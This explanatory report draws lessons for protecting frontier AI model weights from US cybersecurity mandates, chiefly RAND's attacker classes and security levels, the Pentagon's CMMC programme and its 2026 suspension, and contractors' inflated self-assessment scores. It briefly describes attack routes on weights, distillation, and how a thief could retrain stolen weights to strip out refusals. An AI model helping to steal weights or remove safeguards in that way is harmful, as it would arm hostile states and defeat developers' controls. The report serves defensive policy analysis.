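# Lessons from mandated cybersecurity regimes for securing frontier AI model weights

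## Model weights, security levels and the parts of a mandated regime

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. Training adjusts them until the model produces useful output, and for the largest models the weights take up terabytes. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model. A few companies hold the weights of the most capable models, known as frontier models, and security researchers and US officials now regard those companies as targets for foreign intelligence services.

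Governments already require private firms to protect things whose loss would hurt the public. The United States sets security rules for defence contractors, power companies, nuclear plants and firms that sell cloud services to federal agencies, and it checks with varying rigour whether they comply. A comparable rule for AI developers would have to protect model weights from a state-level attacker, meaning a government's hacking or espionage service, or a group with similar money, skill and legal cover.

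### Why weights are worth stealing

The case for guarding the weights in particular is that a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND, a US research organisation, made this case in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), whose terminology later work has largely kept. Producing the weights takes enormous computing power, large amounts of data and engineering know-how; RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost, by its estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief also needs the architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but that is much less information. An engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, a 2024 interview by 80,000 Hours, the RAND study's lead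 author estimated that stealing the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars, not counting talent and infrastructure.

A company cannot invalidate stolen weights the way it can change a stolen password. The best guide to what follows a theft is the experience with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that hosting sites can take copies down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can repost it or keep using it. The developer can fix a flaw in a closed model once for every user, but it cannot make the holder of a copy install the fix. The holder can also train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, because that refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one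 of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

A government that obtained a frontier model this way would avoid the cost of training it. It would have the model without its refusals, running on its own machines, where the developer could not monitor or cut off its use. It could also search the copy for weaknesses that also affect similar models still in use.

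The public evidence of state interest is strong, but much of it concerns distillation, which means putting many questions to a model and training another one on the answers. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, as DiMolfetta reported in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) reports that two months later the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation. In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Distillation produces an imitation and needs no break-in, so these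 findings are stronger evidence of interest than of weight theft. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is weak reassurance, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public.

How much a thief would gain from stealing model weights is debatable. Sebastian Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that the best downloadable model trailed the best publicly available closed one by about three months. By that estimate, someone who stole a model already on sale would gain about three months over anyone using free downloads. The theft would matter more if the developer had withheld the model as too dangerous to release, or if the thief were a state that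 could steal each new generation.

### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Calling model weights "secure" means little without specifying the attacker, so in 2024 RAND sorted attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect AI research methods, repeats these definitions.

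| Attacker class | People and time | Budget for one operation | Examples | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
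| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5 |

The two top classes, OC4 and OC5, are the state-level attackers, and their budgets differ by a factor of 100. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but rarely mount OC5 operations. The budgets understate a state's capabilities because they cover a single operation and exclude the tools, access and legal cover built up over decades. For example, a state that already knows of an undisclosed software flaw pays very little to use it again.

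To work out what each class could do, RAND listed 38 ways of getting at weights, which it calls attack vectors, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code (four vectors)
- compromising existing credentials, for instance by tricking an employee (four)
- undermining the access control system itself (four)
- going around that system, for instance through a forgotten, less protected copy (three)
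- AI-specific attacks, distillation among them (five)
- unusual routes to data or networks, such as wiretaps or the signals that equipment leaks (three)
- physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover (seven)
- attacks through suppliers (three)
- human intelligence, such as bribery, extortion or planting a job candidate (five)

Experts then rated how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5, against an average technology company. Eight vectors were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for a state, so a firm that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against them. The categories are also independent ways to reach the same file. Excellent software security won't stop a bribed engineer from taking it, and a rule that covers only the main servers doesn't protect copies held elsewhere. The scope of a rule, meaning the systems and organisations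 it applies to, therefore matters as much as its strictness.

Each security level comes with a list of controls, which are individual required safeguards such as two-factor login or a log of who opened a file. SL1 is mostly ordinary good practice. SL2 confines the weights to servers and adds mandatory outside reviews. SL3 reduces the number of people who can reach the weights, makes them work through software that resists copying, and adds a programme against insider threats. At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software alone at the critical points and calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. This limit helps the defender because the weights are so large. Two terabytes would take about 23 days to pass through a link capped at one megabyte per second. SL5 cuts the stored weights off from outside networks and requires eight independent layers of defence, compared with four at SL4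 and two at SL3.

RAND borrowed from existing government rules to fill in these lists. SL3 includes NIST SP 800-171, the security requirements for US defence contractors that hold sensitive unclassified data, and the top tier of CMMC, the Pentagon's programme for checking those contractors. SL4 includes the strictest tier of FedRAMP, which authorises cloud services for federal use. RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for top-secret intelligence only at SL5. Each of these requirements is one of dozens at its level. In RAND's scheme, a developer that fully met the contractor rules would therefore have only part of the protection needed to stop criminals and insiders, and would fall short of what is needed to stop a state.

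The lists are less certain than their detail suggests. They come from interviews with 32 experts, who broadly agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 list was sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for SL4. It says an SL4 system "can likely thwart" most standard state operations, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority ones. RAND offered the lists as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and a regulator who turned them into law would be fixing requirements on which experts still disagree.

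In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. Some of the equipment did not exist, and a model that serves customers over the internet cannot run on an isolated network. RAND has since revised part of that judgement. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built SL5 sites for running trained models and concludes that builders could start now with proven technology. These sites would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Work on defining SL5 has also advanced, with a draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Neither document gives a developer a way to run its whole business at SL5.

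### The four elements of a regime

Without a mandate, AI developers may do too little to secure their model weights. They have their own reasons to protect an expensive asset, and several have published security commitments, but a firm competing for customers bears all of the commercial loss from slowing down for security and only part of the harm if a foreign state steals its model. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found the same reasoning behind the security rules for chemical and nuclear plants, where the public would suffer most from a failure. It also records the objection that strict rules could shut out small firms and give foreign competitors an advantage. Before sketching model regimes for AI, the study compared US security regimes in fields from nuclear power to payment cards and found four elements in all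 of them: institutional capacity, requirements, verification and enforcement. Where one was weak, compliance was worse and security gaps were more common.

**Institutional capacity** is the legal authority, expertise and staff of whoever runs the regime. Each can fail separately. Congress let the authority behind the chemical-plant rules lapse in 2023, so the responsible agency can no longer enforce them. Even before that, the cybersecurity guidance for those plants had gone more than a decade without review or update. At the office that enforces HIPAA, the US law on health data, the number of investigators fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, to 60 at one point, while breaches and complaints rose sharply. An AI regulator would find staffing even harder, because few people understand state-level attacks on AI companies and the companies want to hire them.

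**Requirements** are what a rule obliges firms to do. A prescriptive requirement specifies the measure, such as encrypting certain data in a certain way or building a fence. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and lets the firm choose how to achieve it. The chemical rules are outcome-based, with 18 performance standards such as deterring theft. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a university building that holds dangerous chemicals. Requiring a perimeter fence makes little sense on an open campus, where controlled doors on that building would be enough. Prescriptive rules are easier to understand and enforce, as one security manager told them about the rules for classified contracts. Outcome-based rules adapt better to new threats, but someone must judge whether a firm's plan is good enough, and competent reviewers may disagree. Many regimes mix the two approaches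 or set stricter requirements for firms that pose more risk.

RAND's security levels combine outcomes with prescriptions. At SL4, the outcome is stopping an OC4 operation, and the prescription is a list of controls that experts believe would achieve it. An inspector can confirm that each control is in place, but not that the outcome would be achieved. A firm could in principle implement every control and still lose its weights through an attack vector the list does not cover.

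**Verification** is how the regime finds out whether firms comply, and the methods differ in who looks and at what.

- In a self-assessment, the organisation reports on itself. This is cheap enough to cover thousands of firms. HIPAA enforcement relied mainly on such reports in its early years, and when officials began auditing a sample they found widespread non-compliance, with many organisations lacking basic safeguards.
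- In a third-party assessment, an outside assessor does the checking, usually for a fee from the organisation under assessment. The assessor brings distance and expertise but has a client to keep. Tools can fall short as well: in the payment card industry, some approved scanners missed known weaknesses, and firms with serious unresolved flaws received certificates.
- In a government inspection, officials do the looking. They have no client to please and can often compel access, but there are never many of them.
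- In a staged attack, an authorised team tries to break in, by hacking or by force. The other methods examine whether safeguards exist, and this one examines whether they work together against someone who is trying to get past them.

A staged attack that fails shows only that a team of that size, with that much time and those permissions, did not get in. Ten good hackers working for three months roughly reproduce an OC3 attacker, but no company can hire a billion-dollar intelligence operation to test its defences. At the higher security levels, RAND's remedy is to give the testers access to designs and code and to include people who have dealt with intelligence agencies. Common specifications for such tests were still needed in July 2026. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked them second for cost-effectiveness among the field's needs, and ranked audit protocols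 for AI companies seventh for importance. More than 20 leaders and experts contributed to the rankings. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such testing, and the paper discloses this interest.

**Enforcement** covers what happens to a firm that does not meet the requirements. A regulator can fine it, publish its failings, or withdraw something it values, such as a licence or eligibility for government contracts. Withdrawal works only on firms that want what the government offers. It also works poorly when the government depends on the firm, since cutting off an irreplaceable supplier hurts both sides.

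### Paper compliance

Suppose a rule requires a firm to do a weekly review of the log of who opened its most sensitive files. An employee signs a form each Friday and files it. One week the log shows an account copying large files in the middle of the night, but the employee signs as usual and nobody investigates. When an assessor asks for a year of reviews, the firm produces 52 signed forms, and the assessor marks the requirement as met.

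This is paper compliance, which means meeting a rule's documented requirements without gaining the security that its writers wanted. It differs from fraud because the employee did open the log each week, and every sheet is genuine. But nobody at the firm is responsible for acting on what the log shows, and the rule didn't require anyone to be. An assessor who compared the sheets with the log might notice the gap. A staged attack would expose it more directly, because the team running it could copy a decoy file at night and wait to see whether anyone called.

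A cybersecurity expert described to Mitch and colleagues a "check-the-box" exercise, in which firms mistake completing the required steps for being secure. The researchers associate this mainly with prescriptive rules, though under an outcome-based regime a firm can similarly produce an impressive security plan that nobody carries out. A prescriptive rule with honest checks can still push a careless firm to follow RAND's advice for SL2, which is to put the fundamentals in place everywhere and leave no blind spots. But an official or a customer may wrongly treat the certificate as evidence of security against an attacker whom neither the rule nor the check was designed to address.

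Mitch and colleagues could not establish which kinds of regime produce the most robust security, because there is too little public data on how well the organisations under them perform. The evidence has to come from the history of particular regimes, such as CMMC and the power grid's NERC CIP standards. The questions for each regime are whether the organisations under it became harder for a state-level attacker to break into, and whether anyone outside those organisations could tell.

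## The Pentagon's contractor certification: its delays, costs and suspension

The Pentagon's security rules for contractors are a close precedent for a rule on model weights, because they aim to stop foreign governments from copying sensitive files on private companies' computers. The Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies, many of which store its data. It created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to check whether those companies had the safeguards their contracts already required. It suspended the program's outside assessments in July 2026, four months before they were due to become a widespread condition of winning contracts.

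### From a contract clause to a certificate

The security requirements are older than the programme. A contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement NIST SP 800-171 on systems that held controlled unclassified information (CUI). CUI is unclassified information that a law or policy requires or allows agencies to protect, such as technical data about a weapon.

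At first the Pentagon mostly trusted contractors to report accurately whether they were applying the required security controls. According to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, the Pentagon's inspector general found in 2019 that contractors were applying the controls inconsistently. Congress then told the department to develop a single framework, and the department established CMMC in 2020 (GAO, 2026).

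The first version had five levels and relied heavily on outside assessors. Contractors complained about its complexity, the number of requirements and, above all, the cost of outside assessments. Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the Pentagon's suppliers. In November 2021 the Pentagon announced a redesign, CMMC 2.0, with three levels and more self-assessment.

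Writing the redesign into regulation took almost four more years. The Pentagon issued the rule that defines the programme in October 2024. Support inside the government was already weak before it issued the second rule, which puts the programme into contracts. In March 2025 the White House listed the first rule among the previous administration's costly regulations and put its impact at $42.26 billion, as the law firm Wiley notes in *DOD Pauses CMMC 2.0 Implementation*. The Pentagon issued the second rule in September 2025 without significant changes.

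Phase 1 began on 10 November 2025, almost eight years after the clause's deadline, and required only self-assessments. The Pentagon planned to add third-party assessments in November 2026 (Phase 2) and assessments by its own staff in November 2027 (Phase 3). In November 2028 (Phase 4), CMMC would have applied to every covered contract.

### What each level requires and who checks

The level depends on how sensitive the contract's information is. The Pentagon office that needs the work picks the level, and a bidder must have reached it by the award date.

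| Level | Information the firm holds | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often | Planned start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Federal contract information: non-public information about a contract's work | 15 basic requirements | The firm itself, every year | Phase 1, November 2025 |
| Level 2, self-assessed | CUI unrelated to defence | The 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171 | The firm itself, every three years | Phase 1, November 2025 |
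| Level 2, certified | Defence-related CUI | The same 110 | An accredited assessment firm, every three years | Phase 2, November 2026 (suspended) |
| Level 3 | CUI tied to the most critical programmes | The 110 plus 24 more | The Pentagon's own assessors, every three years | Phase 3, November 2027 (suspended) |

At every level, the firm must also affirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2, it may pass with some requirements unmet if it fixes them within 180 days.

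The two versions of Level 2 have the same 110 requirements, which break down into 320 separate points to check. They differ only in whether an outside assessor does the checking. A certification team must include at least three certified assessors. The team reads policies and technical records, interviews employees and tests selected safeguards, according to *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Level 2 does not include a staged attack.

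Only Level 3 directly addresses state-level attackers. Its 24 extra requirements come from a companion list of 35 that NIST, the US standards institute, wrote to counter "advanced persistent threats", skilled intruders who often work for governments and stay in a network for a long time. RAND's scheme places Level 3 within SL3, below the levels meant to stop a state. Level 3 was also last on the schedule, and the suspension came 16 months before it was due to start.

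CMMC's requirements became outdated during the delays. The programme still uses revision 2 of NIST SP 800-171, which dates from February 2020. NIST replaced it with revision 3 in May 2024, before the Pentagon had issued either of its final rules. Officials at the organisations that run CMMC's accreditation and training told GAO that they might need up to a year after a switch to update courses and exams.

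### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 of CMMC and all later milestones. It blamed the programme for "prohibitive compliance costs" that were pushing innovative companies out of defence work (*Forging the Arsenal of Freedom*, Department of War, 2026). Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, describes the two memos behind the suspension. In one, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, halted the move to Phase 2. In the other, Michael Duffey, the under secretary in charge of buying, told contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from their contracts.

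For now, a contract may require only a Level 1 or Level 2 self-assessment, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Officials had to amend open solicitations as soon as practicable and existing contracts by the next option or routine modification. MeriTalk reported that a 3 September memo made the suspension binding on contracting officers.

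Contractors must still protect the data under the 2017 clause and meet all 110 requirements. The Pentagon says it will enforce them through self-assessments and "select government-led assessments", so contractors' compliance will get less outside checking than before.

Davies cited the cost to small firms and the shortage of assessors as reasons for the decision. "The math just simply doesn't math," she told reporters, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*. Duffey argued that the pause would keep companies in the defence industry "at a time when we need them most".

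Duffey's argument shows a weakness in CMMC's enforcement. The main sanction was to deny contracts to firms without a certificate, and the Pentagon was unwilling to do this to thousands of suppliers at once.

### What certification costs

Official estimates of the cost vary by a factor of more than 100, largely because they count different things. With the 2021 redesign, the Pentagon published estimates from $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type. According to CSIS, it estimated that a small company's first Level 2 certification would cost about $102,000, of which only about $31,000 would go to the assessment firm. The rest is the contractor's own time for preparing evidence, writing documents and taking part in the assessment.

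These figures exclude the cost of the security itself. The Pentagon assumed that a firm seeking certification already met the 110 requirements, because the clause had obliged it to since 2017. A firm that fell short might have to buy new login tools, encrypt its data, divide its network into zones and hire security staff, then pay for licences and monitoring every year. CSIS notes that this work can cost more than the assessment and that some critics of CMMC conflate the two costs.

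The Small Business Administration (SBA), the federal agency that supports small firms, published much higher totals on the day of the suspension. SBA (2026) estimated that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with a third-party assessment and about $388,600 with a self-assessment. The agency itemised neither figure, but if it calculated both in the same way, outside certification accounts for about $205,000, roughly a third of the higher total. Firms would still pay the other two-thirds under the suspension, because they must still meet the requirements and assess themselves.

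Many firms, then, are paying for work that they were already obliged to do but put off. Thomas Graham, an executive at Redspin, argues in *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (Graham, 2026) that years of delayed compliance are "finally coming due". Redspin sells CMMC services, so Graham has a commercial interest in certification, but the Pentagon makes the same assumption in its own accounting. A company that had fully complied with its contracts in 2017 would have faced a much smaller bill in 2026.

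The most quoted number from the suspension is "over $7 billion". According to DefenseScoop, Davies drew on SBA data and described it as the annual cost for small and medium-sized businesses "to gain compliance approvals" if the later phases went ahead. She gave no breakdown. Divided among the 120,000 small businesses that the SBA says Phase 2 would have affected, the total comes to about $58,000 a year each, or $175,000 over the three-year life of a certificate. That is more than the Pentagon's estimate for an assessment alone and far less than the SBA's total for compliance. The figure is therefore a poor measure of the cost of checking compliance, because it probably includes some of the cost of security controls that contractors were already required to have.

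Small firms have a cash-flow problem. The Pentagon declined to promise to reimburse the cost of repeat assessments. A contractor that bills the government for its costs may recover some of the money, while one on a fixed-price contract has to build the cost into future bids. A company seeking its first defence contract must pay for the new systems and the assessment before it can compete against rivals that already have both.

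Some firms also pay for a higher certification level than they need. The Pentagon expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but prime contractors, which hold the main contract, often demand Level 2 from subcontractors whose work involves no CUI. According to CSIS, primes do this in case they have to share sensitive data later.

Part of the money spent on compliance goes to paperwork. The best evidence comes from the Cyber AB, the nonprofit that accredits CMMC's assessment firms and had to meet the 110 requirements itself. In its reply to the Pentagon's review, the Cyber AB (2026) says it hired an outside company to run its systems, paid for a separate government-grade Microsoft cloud and bought a practice assessment. It also wrote many documents to match the wording of individual requirements and conducted exercises "solely to satisfy assessment expectations". By its account, two-factor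 login, tight limits on access, activity logs and prompt software updates did the most to reduce risk, while most of the documentation added a burden without a matching benefit. The Cyber AB depends on the programme, so its criticism is more credible than a contractor's would be.

### Too few assessors, or too few firms ready

Davies's second reason, as DefenseScoop reported it, was that more than 100,000 companies needed third-party assessments and there were only about 100 approved assessors. The SBA made the same comparison. But the 100 are assessment firms, each of which employs or hires several assessors. GAO counted 92 firms and 633 certified assessors in December 2025, and by August 2026 the Cyber AB had more than 110 firms and more than 1,100 assessors. The August figures give about 90 companies per assessor, rather than the 1,000 implied by the original comparison.

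The deadline was also less sudden than the comparison implies. Phase 2 would have applied to contracts as they came up, with full coverage only in November 2028. The demand figure may also be too high, because the SBA's 120,000 small businesses include some that could have assessed themselves. Still, only about 2,000 contractors obtained a Level 2 certificate between early 2025 and August 2026, according to the Cyber AB. That is about 2 percent of the companies Davies said would need one.

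So few certificates could mean that assessors were fully booked or that they had few customers. The Cyber AB's reply has no figures on how busy assessors were, but its other numbers allow a rough estimate. In teams of three, 1,100 assessors make about 370 teams, and the 633 assessors of December 2025 made about 210. Two thousand certificates in a year and a half is around 1,300 a year, so each team completed perhaps four to six a year, or one every two to three months. A $31,000 fee would not cover three professionals' salaries for that long. Most of the assessors' capacity therefore went unused, unless actual fees are far higher than the Pentagon's estimate or many assessors work only part-time.

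DefenseScoop reports that some vendors put off preparing for CMMC because of misconceptions about it and the years it took to begin. A firm that isn't ready has no reason to book an assessment it would fail. Until Phase 2, most contracts didn't require a certificate, although some Pentagon offices had begun asking for one early.

The shortage of assessors does little to explain the low number of certificates by mid-2026, but it would have become severe if most contractors had sought certification before the workforce grew. Certifying 100,000 companies every three years means about 33,000 assessments a year. Each of the 370 teams would have to complete about 90, nearly two a week, which is not plausible for a check of 320 points. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. Its assessor numbers had grown by about three-quarters in eight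 months, but even a workforce several times larger would have struggled with 33,000 assessments a year.

Some of the limits on the supply of assessors came from the Pentagon's own requirements. Every assessor must pass a government background investigation that takes several months. The Cyber AB points out that contractors' employees handle CUI every day without such an investigation, while assessors will probably see no CUI in most assessments. The assessment firms must also pass an inspection by the Pentagon's own team. In December 2025, 14 candidate firms were waiting for that inspection, and another 14 had passed it but were not yet authorised to work.

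GAO had warned about this risk four months before the Pentagon suspended the assessment requirement for everyone in July. It found that the Pentagon had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials replied that the supply was outside their control and that they could waive the requirement if necessary. GAO objected that waivers would leave the shortage in place and that frequent use could defeat the purpose of the programme. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such risks.

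The repeated delays rewarded firms that waited. A contractor that paid for certification in 2025 had a certificate that no new contract could require a year later, while firms that did nothing avoided the fee. Davies said that the early movers' money was "not money that is spent in vain" because they had improved their security. That is true of the money spent on controls, but much less so of the money spent on the certificate. Contractors will remember this the next time the Pentagon announces a deadline, and companies in other industries facing a similar rule may too.

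An AI mandate would at first cover far fewer firms. The Cyber AB considers government inspection of the whole defence industry infeasible, but government inspectors could visit every frontier developer several times a year if the regulator could hire people with the right expertise.

### The reform review

With the suspension, the Pentagon set up a task force to review the whole programme within 60 days. Its members come from the department's buying, intelligence, legal and public affairs offices, the SBA and the White House, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026). The Pentagon also asked the public for comments by 14 August. One of the seven questions asked how to improve resilience against attacks, but the stated purpose, as quoted by the SBA Office of Advocacy, was to "definitively reduce compliance and cost burdens" on smaller and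 newer suppliers.

Davies said in September that the request drew over 1,100 responses and more than 10,000 pages (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*). More than half of the respondents supported the pause and some reform. This is good evidence that the programme was unpopular, but many of them were the firms that would have had to pay, so it is weak evidence that the programme was failing. Universities, which hold CUI through defence research, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to Pentagon compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

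Davies also argued that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records a firm's defences on one day while attackers keep changing their methods. She added that CMMC protects data but does not cover production-line machinery, which attackers could target to stop a factory from making weapons.

Her first point is sound, but it applies equally to the arrangement that replaced Phase 2. A Level 2 self-assessment is also a check at one point in time, which the firm performs on itself every three years against the same 110 requirements. If certification's problem is that it measures compliance instead of security, removing the outside assessor does not fix it.

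The assessors raised a version of that objection, asking, in Davies's summary, how the Pentagon would prove that contractors were following the rules. She conceded that the department still had to resolve this. The Cyber AB, which earns its living from third-party verification, argued that there is "absolutely no substitute for third-party verification". In support, it admitted that its own self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and the Pentagon inspection that came later. It blamed a conflict of interest inside any firm, because technical staff who report a gap to their bosses appear to be reporting their own failure. Contractors' record of false self-assessments, which the next section covers, further supports the argument.

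The Cyber AB also claimed that small firms can manage certification, pointing out that about 80 percent of the assessment firms are small businesses that had to pass the same standard without a defence contract to help pay for it. But these firms specialise in security and chose to enter the market, and the Cyber AB admits that some candidates still failed. A family-owned machine shop is much less prepared to meet the standard.

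The Cyber AB and Davies largely agree on the one-day problem. Under current rules, a certified firm that makes a significant change to its network must pay for a complete new assessment. This discourages it from improving its security, since it can lose its certificate by upgrading. The Cyber AB proposed that assessors review only what has changed, and that firms which monitor their systems continuously face fewer assessments. It also suggested cutting the minimum team from three assessors to two, using commercial background checks, and giving credit for certificates from other recognised schemes. It favoured adding staged attacks to the programme, with public funding because contractors often skip them to save money.

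Katie Arrington, who led the creation of CMMC and later served as the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, defended it in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Defense One, 2026). She argued that the standard is right but that the Pentagon applies it to the wrong firms. Two subcontractors doing nearly identical work can face different assessments, because officials decide by hand, and inconsistently, what counts as CUI. Some small firms pay for demanding assessments of data that is not sensitive, while others hold sensitive data under lighter requirements. She proposed that AI sort the data first and an official make the final decision, and that government loans help small businesses pay for security. She opposed a return to relying on firms' "unverified promises".

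The critics support much of her diagnosis. In its summary of the feedback, the Pentagon named inconsistent marking of CUI as a main difficulty for suppliers. Better marking would reduce the number of firms that need certification, which would lower the total cost and the demand for assessors. It would not make passing an assessment better evidence that a firm can withstand an attack. Frontier developers would have less trouble identifying what to protect, because they know which files hold their model weights, though they would still have to track every copy.

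By 27 October 2026 the task force had outlined several short- and medium-term steps to address the programme's long-standing problems, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). When Davies and Duffey announced the review, they had not ruled out cancelling CMMC. A major redesign would probably need new federal rules, and the 2021 redesign took about three years to become a rule. The Cyber AB warned that its assessment firms would not survive another such gap unless existing certificates kept their value and assessments could continue in the meantime. The small size of the assessment workforce was one of the Pentagon's reasons for the suspension, and if the firms close, the Pentagon will have to rebuild that workforce.

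## Defence contractors' self-reported scores, fraud cases and breaches

Since November 2020, defence contractors that hold CUI have had to send the Pentagon a score showing how fully they comply with NIST SP 800-171. The Pentagon checked few of these scores. *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), published in the Federal Register, acknowledges that the Pentagon relied on bidders' own statements and that its assessors verified compliance only "in some instances". Their findings sometimes differed widely from the contractors' self-assessments.

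### How the score works

Under the *CMMC Scoring Methodology* in the US federal regulations (eCFR), a contractor starts with 110 points, one for each requirement. It loses five, three or one for each requirement it has not met, depending on the harm that could result.

| Points lost | What the gap could lead to | Number of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Serious exploitation of the network, or theft of CUI | 44 |
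| 3 | A specific and confined effect on security | 14 |
| 1 | A limited or indirect effect | 51 |

A contractor that met none of these would lose 313 points and score −203, the lowest possible result. The one remaining requirement is a system security plan, a document that describes each system and how the firm protects it. It carries no points because an assessor cannot complete an assessment without it.

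Two of the five-point requirements allow partial credit. A firm loses five points if it has no two-factor login, but three if it has it only for administrators and remote users. It also loses five points if it doesn't encrypt its CUI, but three if it uses encryption that the government hasn't validated.

The score is a reasonable measure of how much work a firm has left, but a poor measure of how hard the firm is to break into, because it totals points across all the requirements and an attacker needs only one way in. A contractor that meets every requirement except two-factor login scores 105, yet an intruder might need only one stolen password. A contractor that misses 20 one-point requirements scores 90 but may be harder to break into.

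### MORSECORP: from 104 to −142

MORSECORP, an Army and Air Force contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that its true score was −142. According to The Record, the consultant found that the company was failing 78 percent of the 110 requirements.

MORSECORP left its self-reported score of 104 in the Pentagon's database for another 11 months. It corrected the score in June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it admitted these facts and agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the case (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP, Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million to Settle Cybersecurity*).

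The company also admitted that until February 2023 it lacked some controls whose absence could lead to significant exploitation of its network or theft of defence data. For more than four years it used an outside email host without ensuring that the host met the required federal cloud standard. It had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the same month it reported the score of 104, so the score rested at best on a brand-new plan.

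The consultant's assessment was far more accurate than MORSECORP's own, but it didn't help the Pentagon because the consultant reported to the company. The government learned of the problem from Kevin Berich, MORSECORP's head of security, who filed a whistleblower suit, according to Foley's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*. A regulator that wants to rely on outside assessments of AI developers would need to receive them directly.

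### Scores before and after a government check

On 1 March 2022 DIBCAC, the Pentagon's assessment centre, announced that it would start reviewing contractors' security plans. *CMMC Update* (Snodgrass, 2022) reports that 156 contractors lowered their scores by more than 100 points each over the next four months. One of them went from a perfect 110 to −203. The announcement alone was therefore enough to produce most of the correction, which also shows how little care those firms had taken when they expected no review.

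The first reviews produced similar differences. According to Etactics' account of a presentation by one of the centre's officials, 16 firms had given themselves an average score of 56, while the government's reviewers gave them an average of −58.

Poorly written security plans probably account for part of that 114-point gap. The reviewers worked from the plans and did not test systems, so a firm could lose points for a working control that it had described badly. Snodgrass reports that many small firms' plans just repeated the requirement, with sentences such as "We have strong passwords". An official warned contractors that they were not ready for a review if their plan still contained the words "Insert name here". The average is also a weak guide to the whole industry because it covers only 16 firms, which may not be typical.

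The centre's fuller assessments are better evidence, and they also found widespread non-compliance. John Ellis, an official at the agency that runs the centre, said that only about 25 percent of some 300 firms met all 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*. About 20,000 companies had entered scores in the Pentagon's database by then, and Ellis said many were "very, very, very high". He worried that these scores gave both the firms and the government a false sense of security. The 25 percent figure is strict, since a firm that missed a single one-point requirement counts as a failure, but it is still hard to reconcile with so many very high scores.

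The kinds of failure matter as much as their number. Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, listed the ten requirements that firms most often failed:

1. government-validated encryption
2. two-factor login
3. finding and correcting system flaws
4. periodic risk assessment
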